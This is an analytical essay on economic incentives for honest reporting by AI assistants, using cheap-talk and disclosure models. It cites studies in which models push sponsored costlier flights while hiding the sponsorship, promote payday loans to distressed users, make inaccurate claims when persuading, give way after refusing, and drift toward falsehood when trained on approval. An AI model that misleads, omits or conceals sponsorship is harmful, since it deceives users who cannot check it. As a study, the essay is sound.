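# Incentives for honest reporting by AI systems that inform people who cannot check them

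## The reporting problem and its terms

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about candidates, products, policies and risks for people who mostly cannot examine those things themselves. Whether an answer is true depends partly on what the assistant can find out and partly on what the company behind it gains or loses from the answer. Economists have studied these incentives for decades, usually in news outlets, experts or sellers rather than AI assistants.

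NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a typical case. Shortly before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, four (Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT) supplied one. Claude's list for a liberal Brooklyn voter whose main concern was abortion rights named one candidate per race.

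The list may well have been right, but a voter with no time to read the candidates' programmes has no time to check the list either, and will rely on it when voting. A shopper who asks which of two dishwashers to buy is in a similar position, and may not learn for years whether the recommended machine was more durable.

### Terms, and an example with two options

The *intermediary* is the AI system together with the company that runs it. It knows more than the people it reports to, and is called the sender in formal models. The *audience*, or receiver, must base its decision on the report and cannot observe the facts. The *state* is the fact at issue, such as how much better one candidate is than another for the person asking.

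A *report* is whatever the intermediary tells the audience about the state, and it can be very short. The prompt in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini a table of survey respondents' positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. Gemini had to fill the last column with the party each respondent should vote for in the 2025 German federal election. Someone who receives only a party's name cannot tell whether another party was a close second.

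Suppose an assistant compares two options, A and B. The state is A's advantage over B, which is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3 and is negative when B is better. The audience knows the range but not the number. It should choose A when the advantage is above 0 and B when it is below. The assistant knows the number and wants the audience to choose A whenever the advantage is above −1. It gets a payoff of 1 if the audience chooses as it wants and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic is the same whether the assistant leans towards A because of a commission, a political preference or something else.

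The *conflict of interest* is the set of states in which the intermediary wants a different decision from the one a fully informed audience would make. Here it covers the states where A's advantage is between −1 and 0, so B is slightly better but the assistant still prefers A. This interval is one unit of a six-unit range, so the two sides disagree in a sixth of cases. Above 0 both prefer A, and below −1 both prefer B. The conflict also affects cases where they agree, because the audience hears the same praise for A whether its true advantage is 2 or −0.5. Without a report, the audience has no reason to prefer either option, since A's average advantage is 0, so its decision depends heavily on the report.

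An *equilibrium* is a way of reporting and a way of reading reports such that neither side would gain by changing its own behavior alone. Suppose the assistant always reported the true number and the audience always believed it. If false reports carry no penalty, this is not an equilibrium, because the assistant would gain by reporting 0.5 when the true advantage is −0.5. An audience that noticed this would start to discount small positive numbers. The concept assumes that the audience knows which way the assistant is biased and has worked out how far to trust its reports. A first-time user of a chatbot may know neither.

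### Lies, honest errors, misleading truths and omissions

People call at least four different things dishonest, and a penalty acts differently on each.

A *lie* is a false report from an intermediary that has the information to know it is false. In the example, the true advantage is −0.5, the assistant has that number, and it reports that A is ahead by 1. For a language model, "has the information" needs a working test, since nobody can directly observe what a model believes. One can check whether the documents the system retrieved contained the correct fact, or whether the model gives it correctly when nothing is at stake. Incentives affect lies most directly because the intermediary could have told the truth with no further research, so a large enough expected penalty changes the report.

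An *honest error* is a false report from an intermediary that did not know it was false. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. One question, described in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. On 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact found that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its answer mistakenly included the arrivals on 1 August.

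Nobody profits from a slip like that, so a penalty has no gain to outweigh. The penalty can change how much care the company takes, meaning how much it spends on live sources and testing, and how readily the assistant answers. If the company pays for wrong answers but not for refusals, the cheap way to comply is to have the assistant refuse more often. Refusals have a lot of room to rise, since assistants declined only 0.5 percent of questions in the 2025 study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, according to heise's *European Broadcasting Union*.

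A *misleading true statement* leaves the audience with a false belief although every sentence is accurate. At −0.5, the assistant lists A's real strengths at length and gives B's one line. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, found a milder version when they tested how three models relay party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The models tended to soften parties' rhetoric, and in Germany this was most noticeable for the right-wing AfD. A voter who reads only the softened version may place a party nearer the centre than it is. The models that judged the answers agreed less on softening than on the other tests of impartiality, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A penalty for false statements does not apply to misleading true ones and may encourage them, because an intermediary deterred from lying can slant the truth instead. To deter both, a penalty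 has to depend on what the audience came to believe.

An *omission* is a failure to pass on information that would have changed the decision. Peters and colleagues gave the models pairs of passages that disagreed about a party's position. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash frequently answered from the first passage and didn't mention the conflict. Someone who sees only the answer has no false statement to object to. To penalise the omission, a regulator needs a rule about what the intermediary should have told the audience and evidence of what information it had. Sometimes the audience can infer something from the omission, as when a shopper finds no price in a recommendation and assumes that the price is high.

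Some answers don't fit neatly into any of these categories. When Peters and colleagues removed the relevant evidence, answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen almost always included a note that it was missing, but many still gave a position from the model's training data. Of those positions, 93 percent (Claude) and 79 percent (Qwen) matched the party's real stance. When the evidence was present but vague, about four in ten answers across the three models included no such note. Such an answer can be right about the party and still misreport how much the evidence supports, which is arguably a false report about a different state.

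### How a penalty on a company reaches a model

The company, rather than the model, pays fines and loses customers. These losses change the model's reports only if the company retrains the model, rewrites its instructions (the standing text that precedes every conversation), or redesigns the product. Product design includes which sources the system searches, when it declines to answer, and how prominently it shows links.

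Election information gives examples of the last. In Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, Katie Harbath, who sits on the board of the nonpartisan group Democracy Works, describes OpenAI's plan to have ChatGPT draw on the group for registration rules, polling places and deadlines from autumn 2026. Anthropic directs Claude's users to TurboVote for similar questions. Harbath points out that such arrangements mostly cover procedure. They do little for a voter who wants help comparing two candidates.

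A model can also behave in ways its company did not intend. In NPR's test, a rule against recommending candidates apparently held for the first answer but failed two or three prompts later. Tim Chambers, who led research on chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), calls these "leaky refusals". A fine for such recommendations would penalize companies that had already tried to prevent them, and would help only if those companies knew how to prevent more of them.

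The effect of a penalty also depends on which product it applies to. IFPG ran some of its tests through an API, which lets outside programmers use a model directly, and Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that it had compared the API with the web version and found similar results. If Anthropic is right, a penalty that improves the company's own app could leave the same model unimproved in other firms' products. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model writes the instructions and earns the profit but does not train the model, so fining the retailer can change only its instructions or its choice of model.

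Formal models leave all this out and assume a sender who sees the state and then picks a report. An AI company chooses training and design in advance, for millions of conversations, and gets roughly the behaviour it aimed for. Results about senders apply to AI systems to the extent that this behaviour is close enough to what the company intended. Penalties in training are a separate matter, because the training procedure makes the penalised kind of answer less likely without anyone losing anything.

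### Use, source-checking and error rates

About half of US adults use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. Only 13 percent use them for news, but six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In Britain, 21 percent of adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, and 1 percent of people call AI their main news source.

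Surveys disagree about how many people use AI tools for elections. Harbath's poll with the Rainey Center, from spring 2026, found that 9 percent of voters had ever used them to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a later survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, which found that two in five Americans had used them to search for election information. Some of the gap may be because the election was closer by then. The wording probably explains more, since people who only looked up a polling place could also answer yes to the second question.

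Few people who read AI search summaries open the sources. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports on a Pew Research Center study that tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15 percent of searches that didn't. They clicked links inside the summary about 1 percent of the time.

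People report clicking through far more often than observed clicks suggest. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42 percent say they click through always or often, according to a Reuters Institute figure quoted by GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Among all respondents in 27 markets, the share is 4 percent, because only 9 percent use chatbots for news. The self-reports and observed clicks concern different products, and chatbot news users are unusually engaged. Still, the Reuters Institute warns that people misremember and flatter themselves when answering such questions, so observed clicks deserve more weight.

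Users don't seem very skeptical of what AI systems tell them. In the Reuters Institute's data, 44 percent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which people consulted a model that gave incorrect information. Their confidence rose from 40 to 76 percent, while their accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent.

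The broadest test of AI assistants' news answers is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to a summary by ASIS, a security industry association, 45 percent of the more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant issue and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers. Gemini accounted for much of that, as the EBU and BBC found a significant sourcing issue in 72 percent of its answers and in fewer than 25 percent of any other assistant's. The models tested are now more than a year old.

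Tests around the 2026 elections range from 5 to 90 percent, mostly because they count different things:

- IFPG's October data on seven chatbots, which NPR reports, show a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of all answers. On voting logistics 13.9 percent were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline.
- Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of election answers from eight models, according to AFP. Its earlier figure of 90 percent, which Anchor Change reports, also counted partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media.
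- The think tank Demos asked about three Scottish constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34 percent of its questions, again according to Anchor Change.

IFPG's breakdown by product is more useful to a designer of incentives than the totals. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The dispute about the API casts doubt on Claude's figure. But if different companies' products differ this much on the same questions, a good part of the error rate is probably within the companies' control.

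The quality of the evidence matters too. Peters and colleagues scored answers for faithfulness, impartiality and calibrated confidence. In the German test, the average score was 97 percent with clear evidence, 86 percent with none, 85 percent with vague evidence and 80 percent with contradictory evidence. These are not accuracy rates, because other language models assigned the scores without human validation and a trivial slip counted as much as an invented policy. The pattern is still worrying, because audiences also find vague or contradictory evidence hardest to check.

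Error counts like these do not separate lies from honest mistakes. Forum AI found more errors about voting logistics than about candidates, and its examples include a Gemini answer that put Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a mail ballot a week too late. A wrong deadline earns Google nothing, so an honest mistake is by far the more likely explanation. If a comparison of two dishwashers favoured the one that earned a commission, it would be counted in the same way.

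## Finding out what the intermediary gains from a false report

Whoever designs a penalty first has to find out which false reports make anybody money, because error counts don't show this. To do so, they have to list the decisions the audience can make, note which one the company prefers in each state of the world, and mark the states where a fully informed audience would choose something else.

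### Mapping the conflict

Suppose the two options in the earlier example are dishwashers, and the company behind the assistant earns a $40 commission when a shopper buys A and nothing when the shopper buys B. If the shopper ends up with the worse machine, the company loses $40 in future business for each unit of quality lost. When A is half a unit worse, selling it brings in $40 and costs $20, so the company still gains from the sale. The commission equals the lost business when A is a full unit worse, which gives the threshold of −1 used earlier. Doubling the commission moves the threshold to −2, and the company and the shopper then disagree in a third of cases instead of a sixth.

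If shoppers never find out which machine was worse, the company loses no future business and wants them to buy A whichever machine is better. Its interests then conflict with theirs whenever B is better, which is half of all cases.

The list of decisions should go beyond "A or B" to include buying nothing, leaving the conversation and asking someone else, because a company may want to prevent any of these. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven situations in which serving an assistant's sponsor conflicts with serving its user. In one, the user has already picked an airline and only wants to book. In another, the user wants a maths problem solved and the sponsor sells tutoring.

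Where the map shows no disagreement, as with the wrong ballot deadline, a false report is an error, and the remedy is better sources and more testing rather than deterrence. Sometimes an outsider gains from the false report, such as a seller who planted false material for the assistant to find.

### Advertising and commissions

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States early in 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The ads appear only on the Free and Go plans. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google put ads into AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December.

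The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's stated rules for ads. Under these rules, ads are labelled and appear below the answer, and advertisers have no influence over what the answer says. Ads do not appear with answers about health, mental health or politics. If OpenAI follows these rules, no advertiser is paying for a false answer. OpenAI still has some conflict of interest, because a shopper who has just read an unfavourable answer about a brand is less likely to click on its ad.

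That conflict could grow. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*, advertisers can now feed their sales data into ChatGPT's ad system. This makes it easier to see which ads lead to purchases. If OpenAI's revenue comes to depend more on purchases, the company will gain more from favourable answers. The Standard also reports that OpenAI is testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers. The conflict with the shopper's interests is plainer when an agent works for the advertiser than when an ad appears under a separate answer.

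Wu and colleagues tested how models behave when a commission can affect their recommendations. They had 23 models act as booking assistants on a travel site and choose between two flights with comparable schedules, where the sponsoring airline's flight cost about twice as much. The instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsors but did not require it. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

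The size of the commission had little effect when Wu and colleagues set it at 1, 10 and 20 percent. Most models responded more consistently to how much money the user had, though some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. Still, the models seem to have favoured sponsors mainly because they were instructed to, so an auditor would probably learn more from an assistant's instructions than from its operator's commission contracts. Telling a model to serve only the customer is not a reliable fix, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time.

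Models can also favour a sponsor without saying anything false. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues found no false statement about price, duration or stopovers in any model's answers, so a fine for false statements would not have applied to any of them. But the models brought up the sponsored flight unasked and often described it more favourably. Among answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, 65 percent on average failed to disclose the sponsorship and 21 percent concealed the price. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, yet it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time.

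General accuracy tests would probably miss the problem too. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), models instructed to work ads into their answers scored only about 2 percent lower on certain benchmarks.

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time and the OpenAI models 53 percent. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1 percent and zero. The models could evidently identify the better flight, so the earlier recommendations were not honest mistakes.

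A table helps less when the sponsored product is harmful. When told to promote payday lenders, the open-weight models promoted such loans to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted these promotions by keyword, and estimate from a manual check that fewer than 2 percent were actually warnings.

### Instructions to persuade

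An operator can also tell a model to argue for one side. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted candidate preference more than traditional video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effect could be different in an ordinary campaign.

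Whether such a model gains anything from saying false things is a separate question, and the best data on it come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In its three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers used an AI fact-checker to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and 81 percent were accurate. The fact-checker's ratings correlated well with those of professionals (r = 0.84).

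Accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. Models were 27 percent more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence than when told only to be as persuasive as possible. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62 percent of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive overall, models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate. Across all conditions, models averaged 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, and 16 percent were inaccurate.

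False claims do not appear to persuade better than true ones. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, while estimated persuasiveness fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Persuasiveness increased with the number of claims, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong.

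If that is right, an operator gains a lot from making many claims but roughly nothing from making false ones instead of true ones. Even a modest penalty per false claim might then be enough to deter them, because the operator could substitute true claims without losing much persuasiveness. But a 2.5-point increase in inaccurate claims is small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from false claims. An operator with a weak case may also run out of true claims.

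An operator can gain a lot from a persuasive model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to earn bonuses. It moved attitudes 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. When the researchers limited AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

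In the same paper's test with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That may not matter to an operator, since a campaign needs the effect to last only until people vote, and a shop only until they buy.

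The audience did little to discourage false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so operators and developers can evidently reduce inaccuracy.

### Training on approval

AI companies commonly use people's ratings of answers to train their models. Someone who cannot check an answer can rate only how good it seems. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate claims were. Ratings based on that feeling would reward accurate and inaccurate claims equally.

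The conflict of interest here differs from user to user. A voter who already likes candidate A will tend to rate praise of A highly, while a voter who likes B will tend to rate it low. A model trained on such ratings may therefore tell each voter what they want to hear, even if nobody at the company wants either candidate to win.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated a related process. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model played 20 people, each of whom read two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the two models on the messages that the majority preferred. The results below are for a variant in which they also trained the models to predict what the simulated readers had thought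 about each message. The gain in win rate is how far the trained model's share of wins against its untrained version exceeded 50 percent.

| Task and model | False or misleading messages before training | After training | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5 points |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 5.9 points |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 3.0 points |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 4.9 points |
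| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.5 points |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 2.4 points |

Falsehood increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In a typical example, a pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's social media posts.

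The table doesn't show that the false claims won the extra customers or votes. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while becoming more accurate. As in the persuasion experiments, some of the false claims look like a by-product of writing more specific, confident text. The remedy for a company that trains this way may be to add an accuracy check to the training signal, because the approval score alone doesn't reward accuracy.

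The models were small and the audience was simulated, though El and Zou confirmed the gain in appeal with real people for one model on one task. Those people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Political preferences of developers and governments

A company may care who wins an election even if nobody pays it. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* asks whether a model's answer on a political issue might favour a party that has paid the company, or reflect the bias of the company's owners. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies supplying persuasive models can tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both campaigns have equal access. A government that controls a developer could do the same with questions about its own record.

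The persuasion experiments show that a model can serve such a preference effectively. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the experiments don't show that any developer has built one in. Lopsided answers don't prove that either. Peters and colleagues found that models soften the AfD's rhetoric more than other parties', but the cause could be a political preference, a general tendency to tone down strong language, or the sources the models learned from.

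### Separating motive from error

A tester can tell these apart by changing who benefits, keeping the facts fixed, and checking whether the false statements change. For the dishwashers, the tester writes one fact sheet and asks the assistant to compare the machines under three sets of instructions: A's maker pays a commission, B's maker pays one, or nobody does. The tester also swaps the brand names and the order of the machines, so that neither can explain the result.

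Suppose that false statements favouring A appear in 12 percent of answers when A's maker pays, 4 percent when B's maker pays and 5 percent when nobody pays. Ordinary error accounts for about 5 percent, and A's commission adds 7 points. With 200 answers per version, the standard error of the 7-point difference is 2.8 points, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. With 50 answers per version, it would be 5.5 points, too large to rule out chance. The tester should also count recommendations, omissions and missing disclosures, because a count of false statements alone would have found no bias in any model in the flight experiment.

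Wu and colleagues did part of this test by drawing the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward one airline could not explain the results. But the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one. Models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor, and some of that gap may reflect an assumption that richer travellers don't mind paying more. Runs with no sponsor, and runs where the cheaper flight is sponsored, would separate the effect of sponsorship from the effect of that assumption.

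The election experiments come close to the opposite case, in which the motive is the same but the number of falsehoods differs. Models on both sides had the same task, yet in all three countries those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia. In a commentary published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know", and note that it happened even when the models were explicitly told to be truthful. This suggests that the cause is error and the remedy is better source material. However, the facts also differed between the two sides, because real candidates have different records and their campaigns make different claims. A cleaner experiment would give the models one invented record and attribute it to each party in turn.

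Changing the instructions cannot remove a preference that came from training. To test whether a developer's model favours the developer's own products, the tester can swap the product names on the fact sheet and see whether the praise follows the name. It might do so because the web is full of praise for that product, so the tester can also run the same sheets through rival companies' models. If they all favour the product, the web is the more likely cause, but a motive is more plausible if only the developer's own model does.

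Outsiders can run most of these tests through an API, but there they write the instructions themselves, so a regulator judging a live product needs the instructions the company actually uses. Auditors should also score only what the user sees. In an early version of Maier and colleagues' replication, the model that scored the answers could also read the hidden reasoning behind them. It counted the sponsorship as disclosed because the word "sponsoring" appeared there, which put the concealment rate at 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original study.

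An error that remains when the sponsor changes can still happen to make the company money, which gives the company less reason to fix it. A regulator with access to the company's correction records could check whether the company fixes errors that lose it money faster than errors that make it money.

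## Predicting the reports when falsehood carries no penalty

Once a designer knows what the company gains from each decision, the next step is to predict what its assistant would report if nobody penalised false reports. This prediction is the baseline for measuring how much a penalty improves the reports. It depends on whether the audience can verify what it sees and whether the company can commit to a way of reporting before it learns the facts. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) varies these two conditions in a single model that covers the standard cases of cheap talk, hard evidence, and a reporting rule fixed in advance. Economists worked out all three for human experts, sellers and prosecutors, so applying them to AI systems is an extension.

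### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a report that carries no penalty in itself, whether true or false, and that the audience cannot verify. A chatbot's answer comes close to this when the user doesn't open its sources.

With no penalty, the assistant that compares A and B recommends A whenever it prefers A, which is whenever A's advantage is above −1, and recommends B otherwise. A shopper who understands this should still follow the advice, because A's advantage lies between −1 and 3 and averages 1 when the assistant recommends A, and averages −2 when it recommends B. The shopper then buys the worse machine in a sixth of cases, compared with half when choosing blind. In those cases the assistant achieves *persuasion*, meaning that the audience makes the decision the intermediary wants but would have made a different one with full information. A more detailed answer would not help, because the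 assistant would pick whatever details led the shopper to buy A in every state above −1.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies decisions that are a matter of degree, such as how much to pay for a machine. In the standard version of the model, the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The audience wants its decision to equal the state, while the intermediary wants the decision to be higher by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision made and the one it wants.

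As in the earlier example, exact reports cannot be an equilibrium, because the intermediary would add b to every number that the audience believed. If the audience then subtracted b, the intermediary would gain by adding 2b, and so on. *Pooling reports*, each of which covers many states, can be an equilibrium. The intermediary reports only which interval the state lies in, and the audience chooses its midpoint.

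The intervals must have particular lengths. Suppose that two neighbouring intervals meet at the state t, and that the lower one has length L and the upper one length U. Their midpoints are t − L/2 and t + U/2. At t itself, the intermediary must be indifferent between the two reports. If it preferred the upper one, it would also prefer it in states just below t and would misreport them. It wants the decision t + b, so t + b has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

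t + b = t + (U − L)/4, and therefore U = L + 4b.

So each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. With b = 0.04 and four intervals, the second term is 0.96, which leaves 4ℓ = 0.04, so ℓ = 0.01. With five intervals, the second term would be 1.6, which is more than 1, so four is the maximum.

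| States pooled in one report | Length | Audience's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

Suppose the state is 0.17, so the intermediary wants a decision of 0.21. The true report leads to a decision of 0.095, which is 0.115 too low. Overstating by one interval, the smallest exaggeration available, leads to 0.345, which is 0.135 too high. The intermediary therefore does better with the true report.

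Criticism is therefore more precise than praise. The top report covers about half of all states, so a reader who hears that a product is excellent learns little more than that it is above average. A larger bias b makes the reports coarser. The maximum number of intervals is seven when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.08 and two when it is 0.12. When b is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval and the reader learns nothing from the report.

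Both sides lose from this vagueness. At b = 0.04, the audience's typical error (root mean square) is 0.115, compared with 0.289 if it had no report. The intermediary's average squared loss is 0.0148, but it would be only 0.0016 if the audience knew the state exactly. Its bias gains it nothing on average because the audience corrects for that bias. A company in this position might welcome a penalty that made its reports credible. The dishwasher company has no reason to welcome one, since shoppers already buy what it wants them to in every state.

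The interval rule gives the most information that cheap talk can convey. Less informative equilibria also always exist, including one in which the audience ignores everything it hears. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the intermediary learned the state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

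### Hard evidence

*Hard evidence* is information that the intermediary can show or withhold but cannot fake, such as a certified test result. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman on commission may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport it. Milgrom shows that the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase, even though he would like the buyer to think well of every product.

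Suppose a dishwasher has a certified score that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and shoppers know the seller has the score.

1. If shoppers assumed that a machine with no published score was average, they would expect a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then publish.
2. The silent sellers would now have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 would publish.
3. That would leave the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would publish as well.
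4. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and shoppers would read silence as a 1.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom's general proof, which he credits largely to Sanford Grossman, is shorter. A seller can always show everything, so no product ends up with a lower estimate than its evidence supports. But the estimates have to be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. The same reasoning applies to vague claims, so if a seller says a machine scores "at least 3", shoppers should conclude that it scores exactly 3.

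Unravelling requires an audience that can tell when something is missing. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the least favourable one reported. A chatbot that found twenty facts about a machine could likewise list only the three most favourable true ones.

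The argument weakens further if the audience does not know whether the intermediary has any evidence, a problem the accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is bad stays silent, and buyers cannot tell whether the seller is hiding a bad result or has learned nothing.

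If half of all dishwashers have never been tested, sellers with a score of 3 or more still publish, but those with a 1 or a 2 now do better by staying silent. Shoppers who work this out value a machine with no score at 2.57, which overrates the worst machines and slightly underrates the untested ones. If only a tenth of machines are untested, silence is worth 1.71 and only sellers with a 1 hide their scores, but some bad scores will stay hidden as long as silence can have an innocent explanation.

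An assistant's omission can have many innocent explanations. If an answer doesn't mention that a machine is noisy, the assistant may have found nothing about noise or judged it unimportant, but it may also have left it out to protect a sale. A record of what the assistant retrieved would separate the first explanation from the other two, but users rarely see one.

Unravelling also fails when the audience isn't suspicious enough. If shoppers keep assuming that a silent seller is average, their estimate stays at 3, and sellers with a 1 or a 2 never have a reason to publish. Fréchette and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Jin and colleagues in which people trusted silence too much and senders responded by withholding more. They also cite field studies that found incomplete disclosure on nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene cards.

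In the flight-booking experiments described earlier, models often failed to disclose sponsorship. A fully suspicious traveller would assume that any recommendation without a statement about sponsorship was paid for. Probably few real travellers are that suspicious, so the company loses little when the model doesn't disclose sponsorship.

An assistant's statement also remains cheap talk, not hard evidence, for users who don't check the source, even when evidence for it exists. The assistant can misquote a test score as easily as it can quote it correctly, and few users open the source. Real cases often fall between cheap talk and hard evidence, as in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), where false reports are possible but lower the sender's payoff.

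### A reporting rule fixed in advance

A company may also be able to choose its reporting rule before it learns the facts, announce the rule to the audience, and stick to it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked which rule a sender in this position would choose. Their example is a prosecutor who decides what investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The same numbers apply to a company that recommends products.

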